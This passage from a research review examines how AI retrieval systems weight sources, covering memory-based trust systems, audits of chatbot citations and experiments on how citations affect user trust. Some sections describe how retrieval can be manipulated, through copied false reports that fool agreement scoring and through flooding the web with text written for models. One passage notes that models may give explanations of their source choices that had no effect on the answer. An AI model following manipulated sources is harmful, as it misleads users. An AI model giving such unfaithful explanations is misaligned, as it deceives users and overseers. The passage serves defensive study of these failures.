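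Zhang and colleagues supplied eight past reports for each source, which comes closer to a real track record, but the records did not change within a scenario. Using them also took less skill than tracking changes in reliability would. Qwen3.5-27B identified the better of two unequal records 99% of the time but correctly stated how many reports each source had got right in only 55% of cases.

The advisers in Robinson and colleagues' experiment also kept the same aim throughout, so the results do not show what happens when a helpful adviser becomes harmful. The program's formulas give some idea. If an adviser that had earned a trust of 0.99 started to recommend actions that the model values at −0.6, and the model's own success rate was 70%, the program would follow the first six harmful suggestions and reject the seventh. The program has no forgetting factor and cannot take account of news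 that the adviser has a new employer.

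## Tests of systems built to learn which sources to trust

Robinson and colleagues' program is one of several attempts to help a language model weight its sources. Others range from a fixed table of weights to memories that change after every verified answer. Researchers have mostly tested these systems on sources whose reliability stays constant, so the evidence that they can find a good source is much stronger than the evidence that they can detect when one becomes less reliable.

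### Fixed weights

The simplest system ranks documents by their similarity to the question, multiplied by a fixed weight for the type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested this on 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones. Over ten questions, the weights raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%, but the average number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4. The misleading documents also had accurate labels, such as "AI-generated", and one falsely labelled as a government page would avoid the penalty.

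A fixed weight does not fall when a source becomes less reliable, and it applies in full to every copy of a report. Suppose five news sites reprint a false report, an independent laboratory publishes a correct one, and all six documents have a similarity of 0.80. Established news has a weight of 0.75 and organisations' reports have a weight of 0.70, so each reprint scores 0.60 and the laboratory's report scores 0.56. The reprints fill all five places, and the correct report is left out.

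The researchers also tried adjusting the weights after each question. Their rule adds 0.015 to a source type's weight when they expected that type to be relevant, and subtracts 0.025 when the document is misleading. A type that produced three misleading documents for every five good ones would therefore keep its weight. Because the rule adjusts whole types, misleading documents from one captured ministry would lower the weight of every government page.

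### Agreement between documents

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility without any track record. Their method turns each retrieved document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and assumes that there is an unobserved "true" document. A document's credibility depends on how close it is to the true one:

credibility = 1 / expected squared distance from the true document

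Nobody can measure this distance directly. But if the documents' errors are independent, the squared distance between two documents is, on average, the sum of their squared distances from the true one. For three documents A, B and C, this gives:

A's squared distance from the true document = (AB + AC − BC) / 2

Here AB is the squared distance between A and B, and so on. The system then either gives the language model a credibility rating for each document or changes how much the model attends to it.

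The assumption that sources are independent fails when they copy each other. Suppose A and B are lightly edited versions of the same false report, with a squared distance of 0.1 between them, and C is a laboratory report at a squared distance of 1 from each. The formula gives A and B a credibility of 20 each and C about 1.05, so each copy of the false report scores 19 times as high as the laboratory report.

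Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable but similar to each other. They consider this rare. That may be true of ordinary factual questions, but it is less reassuring for a news story that many sites have reprinted. But the method usually helped in their tests. For example, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 43% to 50% on questions that require combining several facts.

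A method with no memory has one advantage when sources change, because it has no old record to mislead it. If a newspaper changes hands and its report on the water contradicts three independent reports, the method gives it low credibility the same day. But it would do the same to a correct scoop that contradicted the other reports, and it would learn nothing from either case.

### A running score for each source

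*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* tests a system that learns about individual sources. Each source starts with a score of 10. When a document contributes to an answer, the system measures how important the document was to that answer. It then adds this amount to the score of the document's source if the answer was correct and subtracts it if the answer was wrong.

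The researchers created six sources by corrupting between 0% and 100% of the relevant text in each. As the system answered more questions, the share of documents it took from the clean source rose from about 40% to over 80%. With a small Llama model, accuracy was 43% or 50%, depending on how the system measured importance, compared with 31% for a system that ignored the source. When each source held only some of the documents, accuracy rose only from 29% to 30% or 31%. In that setup, the system sometimes chose an irrelevant document because it came from a source with a high score.

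The corruption levels never changed during the test, so it could not measure how slowly this cumulative score would respond if the clean source became corrupted.

### How BaRe-Mem works

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that also considers the question and the answer. A central language model can consult six adviser models. A memory estimates how likely each adviser is to be right about the current question, and how likely the central model is to be right on its own.

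The memory represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The list has a block for every adviser, and the block for the adviser that gave the answer contains the central model's internal representation of the question. The other advisers' blocks contain zeros. The list ends with a representation of the answer itself and a constant. The memory multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results:

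predicted score = adviser's weights × question + answer weights × answer + constant

Each adviser has its own weights, so the memory can learn that an adviser is good at science and bad at logic without being given a list of topics. All advisers share the answer weights, which can capture what wrong answers tend to have in common.

When a verdict on an answer arrives, the memory records 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. It then updates its weights:

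new weights = old weights + gain × (result − predicted score)

This resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but the gain depends on how uncertain the memory is. The gain is large for unfamiliar kinds of question and shrinks as results accumulate. Another formula converts the score and its uncertainty into a probability, which is 50% before any results arrive.

The memory then changes how strongly each adviser's text influences the central model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text, and BaRe-Mem multiplies the raw attention on each adviser's words by:

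(adviser's reliability / best adviser's reliability)^γ

The exponent γ sets the strength of the effect. If γ is 1 and two advisers have reliabilities of 80% and 40%, the second adviser's words get half their usual raw attention. The best adviser always keeps its full influence, even if its reliability is only 20%, so the system also needs a way to ignore all of them. It estimates how accurate the central model would be with advice:

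accuracy with advice = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

T is the best adviser's estimated reliability, κ is the central model's accuracy on its own, ρ is its accuracy with good advice, and δ is how much accuracy it loses with bad advice. The memory learns ρ and δ from earlier questions. The central model consults its advisers if this estimate is at least κ.

Suppose a model is right 65% of the time alone and 90% of the time with good advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. It should consult the best adviser if that adviser is at least 44% reliable. If the model were right 80% of the time alone, the threshold would be 67%.

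### How well BaRe-Mem resists bad advice

Feng and colleagues replaced some of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one central model, Qwen3-14B, on 17,403 questions from six of the harder benchmarks.

| | No advice replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Always consulting, without the memory | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
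| Always consulting, with the memory | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted | 90% | 76% | 21% |

When all the advice was misleading, weighting the advisers raised accuracy by 4.1 points, and giving the central model the option to answer alone raised it by another 13.9. BaRe-Mem did slightly better than the central model answering alone, perhaps because a few of the advisers' answers were still correct. The other five central models showed the same pattern, with BaRe-Mem scoring 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than the model answering alone.

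On three easier benchmarks, bad advice did little harm. When all the advice was misleading, Qwen3-14B scored 72.9% working alone, 73.2% when it always sought advice without the BaRe-Mem memory, and 74.5% with BaRe-Mem.

With the memory, accuracy improved clearly even when the researchers revealed the results for only about 170 questions, or 1% of the total. But each question can provide seven results, one for each adviser and one for the central model, so 170 questions could mean nearly 1,200 verified answers.

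The memory's probabilities are less trustworthy than its rankings. When an adviser's accuracy was close to 0%, the estimate stayed at around 20%. In the simplest case, the formula always gives an estimate between about 16% and 84%, however long the record is. On a yes-or-no question, 84% reliability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5, while 99% corresponds to 99. An operator would have to recalibrate these estimates before using them as weights or showing them to users.

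### What happens if an adviser changes

BaRe-Mem's published update has no forgetting factor, so each new result counts for less than the one before. In the one-variable case, with a prior precision of 1 (a modest amount of initial uncertainty), a result that follows n others closes 1/(n + 2) of the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The first result closes half of the gap, and the 201st closes 1/202 of it.

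If this simplified memory tracked the newspaper that was right on 190 of 200 claims before its sale and 10 of 20 afterwards, its estimate of the newspaper's reliability would fall only from 81% to 79%. If an adviser gave 200 right answers and then only wrong ones, the estimate would take 200 errors to return to 50%. A beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would fall below 50% after seven errors.

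In an appendix, Feng and colleagues prove that the order of the results does not affect the memory's final state. They present this as an advantage, and it is one if the advisers never change. But it also means that the memory, like a single accuracy figure, cannot show whether an adviser is getting better or worse.

The full system might respond faster than the simplified one. The gain is still large for unfamiliar kinds of question, and the answer weights might help it recognise bad answers from an adviser with a good record. Feng and colleagues list adapting to changes in reliability as a goal for such a memory, but they do not test it. The share of misleading advice stays the same within each run, and no adviser changes midway through any test in the appendix. The appendix's section on adaptation speed measures how quickly the memory learns about workers it has no record of.

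A forgetting factor would be easy to add. Before each update, the system could multiply its accumulated evidence by, for example, 0.99.

### Σ-Mem, which does forget

Two of the same researchers had already built a memory with a forgetting factor. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, store a table of numbers for each adviser that records how well it did on different kinds of question. For a single kind of question, the update is essentially:

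new score = γ × old score + result

Here γ is the forgetting factor (not the exponent in BaRe-Mem), and the result is 1 or −1. If an adviser's reliability never changes, the signal-to-noise ratio of its score is proportional to √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore roughly triples this ratio but, as usual, slows the response to drift.

Σ-Mem also records which advisers tend to be right and wrong together. This usually improved its choices, but it doesn't discount copies. If two advisers have a positive link and both look plausible, the formula that selects an answer raises confidence in both, so an adviser and its copy can reinforce each other.

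To test whether Σ-Mem could adapt, the researchers used three advisers with different strengths. They took questions that the usually strongest adviser had answered correctly and another adviser had answered wrongly, then swapped the two answers in up to 90% of them. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B and for a beta model with a forgetting factor of 0.9 that keeps one overall score per adviser.

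| | No answers swapped | 50% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B choosing without a memory | 67.2% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with Σ-Mem | 72.8% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Beta model | 51.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Always choosing the adviser that was best overall | 55.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% |

With no swaps, Σ-Mem benefited from information about which adviser was good at which subject. The beta model lacked this information and did worse than always choosing the same adviser, partly because its short memory made its scores noisy. With 90% swaps, one adviser was better than the others overall, and Σ-Mem had almost no advantage over the beta model.

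At 50%, Σ-Mem made the model less accurate. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory was accurately reflecting ambiguous evidence, since half of the history supported each pattern. A memory could pass through a similar stage after a newspaper is sold, when about half of the memory's remaining evidence comes from before the sale. But the swaps were spread throughout the test, so the test doesn't show how long this stage would last.

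### Trust profiles in words

A language model can also write its own summary of each source's record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to overlook the record when it appeared beside the current answers. The researchers trained a small model with one adviser that was always right and another that was always wrong, then swapped their roles on the final question. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, which suggests that the model had been judging the current answers and had made little use of the advisers' records.

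Their method therefore has two stages. The model first sees only the advisers' past answers, usually from five rounds, and writes a profile of how far to trust each adviser. It then sees the new question, the advisers' answers to it and the profile, but not the past answers. In a test with one reliable and three deceptive advisers, the method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 90 general knowledge questions from 84.4% to 97.8%.

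However, when the researchers made the trusted adviser wrong on the final question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%, which confirms that the model was using the profiles. A system that relies on a track record will often be misled the first time a good source fails, so the speed of its recovery matters more. The test ended after that question, so it could not measure recovery. Zhou and colleagues leave changes in reliability to future research and warn that a trusted adviser could later be compromised.

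Written profiles could suit sources whose reliability changes, because they can describe a pattern that is lost in a single score. For example, a profile could show that a newspaper was right until March and has made four errors since.

### Adapting to a new speaker

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) included a switch partway through the test. Models built structures from coloured blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. Assuming that the missing detail matched the previous structure was always correct for Pia but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for Lisa. The model saw the intended structure after every attempt.

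When the researchers asked for confidence ratings on a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated its work on Lisa's incomplete instructions 0.6 points lower than on Pia's. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

In a second experiment, a model could ask a question, but lost 5 points for doing so. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Guessing therefore earned 10 points on each of Pia's incomplete instructions but lost an average of 3.3 on each of Lisa's, while asking earned a net 5 points with either. The best policy was to guess when Pia's instructions were incomplete and ask when Lisa's were.

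None of the models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, although its ratings had distinguished the speakers best. Gemini asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. The experiments on stated track records showed the same gap between judging a source and acting on that judgment.

The models that started with Lisa also had to readjust when Pia replaced her. GPT-5.1 regained its confidence quickly, but some of Gemini's mistrust carried over to Pia, even though a message had announced the new speaker. Similarly, a system might keep doubting a newspaper after a good owner replaces a bad one. But Bila and colleagues changed the speaker's name along with the speaker, which made the change much easier to notice than a change of owner at a newspaper that keeps its title.

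None of the studies in this section changes a known source's reliability partway through and counts how many results the system needs before it recovers. Researchers could build such a test from existing data, for example by swapping two advisers' answers in the second half of BaRe-Mem's 17,403 questions and counting how many questions pass before the memory ranks the two correctly. They could repeat the test with a gradual decline, and with a notice announcing the change.

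### Old information that keeps its influence

Telling a language model that information has changed might not be enough to make it disregard the earlier version. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in conversations where a user changes a detail of a request. They used 214 pairs of dialogues. The two dialogues in each pair gave the same detail in the same place, but only one later replaced it. They then blocked the model's access to the original mention and measured how much this reduced the model's support for the old detail compared with the new one.

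The reduction averaged 14.66 on a logarithmic scale when the detail was still current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it, so the old mention kept about 43% of its influence. Immediately after a change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention and the other four showed no clear difference.

This influence doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In a related test, models had to choose the current detail in both dialogues of a matched pair. Their success rates ranged from 3% to 72%, and larger models generally did better.

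The details in these tests were requests from users, so the results may not apply to source ratings. But if a long prompt first calls a newspaper reliable and later adds that it has been sold, the first statement may well still affect the answers. It would be safer for an operator to keep the ratings outside the conversation and supply only the current rating with each question.

### Who supplies the verified outcomes

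Systems that learn from experience need to be told which answers were right, and in these experiments that information usually came from a benchmark's answer key. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted weights using labels prepared in advance. Zhou and colleagues rewarded some models during training for naming the reliable adviser, which required knowing which adviser was reliable. CrEst doesn't need to be told which answers were right because it relies on agreement among sources, but sources can easily fake agreement by copying one another.

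How well answers are checked can matter more than the memory. In another test of BaRe-Mem, a lead model divided 2,417 multi-step questions among other models and could try another model if it rejected an answer. When answers were checked against the answer key, BaRe-Mem's completion rate was 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points higher than that of a system that only counted each model's past successes. Using the answer key instead of the lead model's own checks improved BaRe-Mem's results by 11.6 to 14.2 points. Even when the lead model checked the answers, BaRe-Mem's memory was updated using the answer key, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it learned from mistaken verdicts.

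Verdicts may also be scarce. When Feng and colleagues varied the share of questions with feedback from 5% to 100%, Σ-Mem's accuracy improved as feedback increased. Σ-Mem reduced the weight of past verdicts after every question, even those without feedback. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a verdict on one question in 20, each verdict would lose 88% of its weight before the next one arrived. A system with few verdicts should therefore forget much more slowly or only when a new verdict arrives.

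The blockchain system can take its verdicts from users. But someone who asks whether the water is safe usually doesn't know the answer, and may approve a false report because it sounds right. The system then raises the source's score in proportion to the document's influence on the answer, so the false documents that influence answers most raise their sources' scores most. The blockchain makes it hard to alter the scores secretly and records which query led to each update, but it cannot show that the user's verdict was correct.

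Professional checkers would make fewer mistakes, but they are expensive. If each of the nearly 1,200 answers in BaRe-Mem's small sample took half an hour to verify, one person would need about 15 weeks to check them all. News reports can take longer to verify because the evidence may not exist yet. If a laboratory takes three months to publish its results on the town's water, a system that logged the newspaper's report can still score it then, but it has no verdict to learn from until that point.

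## Audits of AI search and experiments on explaining trust to readers

Companies that run AI search products reveal little about how they weight sources, so outsiders ask the products questions and record which pages the answers cite. A citation is only indirect evidence of trust, because a system may link to a page that hardly affected its answer, but it is usually the only evidence a user sees.

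### Grokipedia as a source

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok, on October 27, 2025. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero reported in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (2025).

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles, collected in its first days, with Wikipedia's. A notice crediting Wikipedia appeared on 56% of the articles, but some of the others also contained copied text. One article without the notice, about an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

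Grokipedia also used worse sources, at least by Wikipedia's standards. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia has an advantage when its own editors supply the ratings, so the researchers also used scores that combine several outside ratings. By those scores, very low-quality sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

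Some of the added citations could not support the claims attached to them. Tuquero found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. It cited a magazine article from 2017 for this claim. A program that compared the two dates would have caught the error.

In early 2026, *The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. The questions covered subjects such as Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo asked similar questions and also got answers that cited Grokipedia. GPT-5.2 cited the site only on more obscure topics, not on those where the site was known for misleading claims. This is not very reassuring, since people are least likely to have checked obscure articles.

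A dozen questions are too few to measure how common such citations are. Ahrefs, which sells search traffic data, found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%. The figures come from an article in The Verge, which beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes at length. In the same article, the head of another analytics firm said that Google's AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often listed it among the first.

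According to Gizmodo, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it wants its model to use many different public sources and points of view. It said that it filters out some links associated with serious harm, and that citations show users which sources informed an answer. Some users reported that Anthropic's Claude had also cited Grokipedia, and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Gizmodo. Citations leave users to judge the source themselves, and a link to Grokipedia doesn't show that much of the site's text came from Wikipedia.

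An error on Wikipedia can therefore pass into Grokipedia, and a chatbot that cites both sites will seem to have two independent sources for it. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only 445 of Grokipedia's references, about 1 in 100,000, linked to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so readers can rarely see the connection there. If volunteers later correct Wikipedia, Grokipedia may keep the error. The copying would become circular if a newspaper took the error from a chatbot and a Wikipedia editor then cited the newspaper. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia, but that would not stop them from citing the newspaper.

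*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a later count that Ahrefs published on March 3, covered Google's AI tools and others as well as ChatGPT. It reports 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia received about 23 times as many AI citations per search-engine visit.

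Google had already begun to rank Grokipedia lower in late January or early February. Peec AI, a company that tracks AI citations, found that ChatGPT and two of Google's AI tools cited it less at exactly the same time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) described a further decline in April. The size of the fall is less certain. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* puts it at 87% for AI Overviews and 100% for ChatGPT, but also dates Google's first citation of Grokipedia to more than three weeks before the site launched.

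Peec AI's explanation is that ChatGPT, like Google's own tools, finds many of its pages through Google Search. If so, a single decision by Google changed what several AI systems cited, so their agreement was not independent evidence that Grokipedia was a poor source. A good source could disappear from their answers in the same way.

Citations can also shift without any sign that the source has changed. Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from July 18 to August 7, 2026, but only 0.52% from August 14 to 17, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Reddit's accuracy is unlikely to have fallen that much within a week, so the cause was probably a change in ChatGPT or the search system behind it.

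### Audits of AI search

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of AI answers about news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy errors affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The EBU noted some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

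The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The assistants have changed a great deal since the audit, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the audit's figures at a United Nations event in July 2026. The sourcing figure measures whether an assistant attributed its claims properly, not whether it chose a reliable source. An answer that correctly attributes a false inflation figure to a captured statistics office has no sourcing problem by this measure.

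*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations between real users and 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets. A small number of outlets received most of these, and the models rarely cited outlets with low credibility ratings. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited the *Times of India* group's website, and Perplexity's cited the BBC.

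Yang took the quality ratings from a list published in 2023, but the conversations date from the spring of 2025, so an outlet that declined in 2024 would still have counted as high-quality. Another audit, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), used ratings from Media Bias Fact Check and found that Bing's results scored higher for credibility than those of the other search engines it tested. Media Bias Fact Check now classifies the CDC as a questionable source, so the same links to the agency could score differently from one year to the next. Auditors should record the date of the ratings they use, and preferably use ratings that apply to the date of each cited article.

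Many of the pages that AI search cites come from sites that nobody has rated. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages, extracted the text of 19,154, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

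The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 texts of known origin, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion in the audit, about 23% of the pages were AI-generated. Those pages may still be accurate, which Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check.

In the audit, 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. Most domains appeared only once or twice, so a system that scores sources individually would have almost no record of them. Its starting weight for an unfamiliar site therefore matters more than its formula for updating that weight, and copying the beta model's starting score of 1/2 would have large consequences.

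### State media and text written for models

Some groups try to influence AI answers by flooding the web with text for models to find. Audits can measure how often chatbots cite propaganda outlets, but they seldom show whether flooding caused the citations.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 300 chatbot responses about the war in Ukraine. Nearly 18% of them cited sources linked to the Russian state. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, ISD tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Some of the questions were deliberately biased. ISD identified sources by their citations, so the 18% figure could include answers that cited a Russian outlet to dispute its claims.

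This rate is compatible with Yang's finding that AI search rarely cites poor news sources. Yang's conversations covered many topics, from sport to software, whereas ISD chose a subject that Russian state media cover heavily. The average rate across all topics can be low even when the rate is high on the topics a government most wants to influence.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarized the outlets' articles. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots did this after finding web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Because the testers asked for these outlets by name, the results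 don't show that the chatbots would have chosen them unprompted. Still, a user who asks for RT's view of the war could benefit from a sentence on who controls RT.

### Whether labels and citations help readers

Before AI search became common, researchers tested whether ratings beside links would improve people's choice of news. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, offers a browser extension that shows a green or red label beside links in search results and social media feeds. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett and colleagues, 2022) tested the extension by randomly encouraging some Americans to install it. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in false claims, though people who had been reading the least reliable news showed signs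 of improvement.

That experiment tested labels on links that people could choose to open. In an AI answer, the system has already chosen and summarised the sources, so any information it shows about them mainly affects whether people believe the answer.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how references affect trust in AI answers among 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and rated how much they trusted each answer. Adding references and links increased trust. The increase was the same when the links were broken or the AI had invented the references.

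Other features had similar problems. Some participants saw a note with the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. The researchers picked this number at random, from 65% to 95% in one version and 5% to 35% in the other, but high percentages still raised trust and low ones reduced it. Highlighting passages according to the AI's confidence reduced trust whether that confidence was high or low. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a reason to add links and leave out warnings.

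Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random and unrelated to the answer. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed the problems, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

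Surveys suggest that many users don't check the original sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often clicked through to original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder reports 4% for chatbots and 19% for search engines, but these are shares of all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents get news from chatbots each week, so the two chatbot figures are consistent.

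Other surveys give lower figures for users of AI answers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that one third of people in six countries said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links. People may overstate how often they click, and only 44% of the chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more, but they spent less time evaluating the results.

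Yang examined 1,534 cases in which users compared two answers that both cited news and chose the one they preferred. The quality of the cited outlets had no significant effect on the choice, so a company that trains its search system on such preferences will get little or no signal to cite better outlets.

An explanation of sources should therefore help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not just increase trust. Suppose people believe 70% of a system's correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. If an explanation raises these figures to 80% and 70%, people trust the system more but are no better at telling the answers apart. If it leaves the first figure at 70% and lowers the second to 40%, people trust the system less but are much better at telling them apart. Researchers can measure this only if their tests include incorrect answers and unreliable sources, as Li and Aral's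 did with invalid links.

### What a useful explanation contains

None of these experiments tested an explanation of how a source's reliability had changed. CNET's dated ratings on Wikipedia make a good example of what one might contain. Suppose a user asks whether an old router is still worth buying, and the system relies on a CNET review from June 2021. It could add this note:

> CNET published this review in June 2021. English Wikipedia's volunteer editors have not agreed whether CNET's articles from that period are reliable, after reports that CNET's owner pressed writers to favour advertisers. They rate CNET's technology articles from before October 2020 as generally reliable. An independent test of the router would be better evidence, but the search found none.

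The note gives the rating for the article's date, the reason for the rating, who gave it, where raters disagree, and what evidence could change the conclusion. The table compares this note with two simpler designs.

| What the user sees | What the user learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the review | Where the claim came from | Any sign that the review's date matters |
| "CNET: 65/100" | That somebody has doubts about CNET | Who has them, why, and for which years and topics |
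| The note above | Why this review needs more caution than an older one | How often CNET's reviews were right in 2021, which Wikipedia's editors did not measure |

Editors lowered the rating of CNET's 2021 articles only later, so a system should store both the old and new ratings and be careful about which one it shows. A user deciding whether to buy the router needs the current rating of the 2021 article, while someone investigating why the system recommended the router in 2021 needs the rating the article had then.

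A score such as 65/100 usually looks more precise than the evidence behind it. If it means that 13 of 20 checked claims were right, the source's true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Reporting the count instead takes only a few more words and shows how few claims were checked. A score converted from Wikipedia's verdict would not be based on such a count.

The note's main disadvantage is its length, about 60 words. ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per response in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, so notes for all of them would come to nearly 900 words, which few people would read. A system could write notes only for sources that the answer depends on and whose reliability is in dispute or has changed. It could also shorten the note to "CNET review from 2021, a period when its reliability is disputed" and put the rest behind a link. Since many users never click,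 the short version has to contain whatever might change their decision.

The explanation must also match how the system produced its answer. Language models' stated preferences between sources often differ from their actual choices, so a model that writes its own explanation may give reasons that had no effect on the answer. It might write that it gave the CNET review less weight because of the dispute when it had followed the review completely. Or it might write that it chose Grokipedia for its detailed coverage when it chose the page because Google ranked it highly.

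A developer can test for this by changing one thing at a time. If the system gives the same recommendation without the review, the review did not determine it, and the note should not suggest that it did. If the developer keeps the review but changes CNET's rating from disputed to generally reliable, and the answer's wording and confidence stay the same, the rating had no visible effect. Answers can vary by chance, so each version needs several runs. Testing every question this way would be too expensive, but a company could test a random sample of questions and correct or remove the kinds of explanation that fail. The parts of the note that describe CNET's record don't need the model, because a program can copy them from the stored ratings.

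## Who decides which sources count as reliable

The example note about CNET relies on a rating from Wikipedia's volunteers. An AI company could also buy ratings from a firm, survey ordinary readers, leave the decision to its own staff or follow a government's instructions. Any of these groups could be captured by special interests, just as a newspaper can.

| Decider | Who takes part | Published reasons | How a source can object | How capture could happen |
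|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer editors | Almost anyone, though experience helps | The whole debate and a closing statement | Ask for another public discussion | A like-minded group outlasts its opponents |
| Rating firms | Employees | Criteria, scores and explanations, partly behind a paywall | Comment before publication, or change its practices | Pressure from customers or regulators |
| Crowds | Survey participants or volunteers | Usually only the totals | No one to appeal to | Fake accounts or one-sided recruitment |
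| AI companies | Employees | General principles | Seldom any formal route | Pressure from owners and business partners |
| Governments | Officials and legislators | Letters, orders and court filings | Go to court | A ruling party protects its allies |

### The Anti-Defamation League dispute

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes widely cited counts of antisemitic incidents. In April 2024, Wikipedia's editors began to discuss whether the ADL was reliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and on antisemitism, and whether its database of hate symbols was reliable. About 120 editors took part over two months. Some defended the ADL in every context, while others called it "categorically unreliable".

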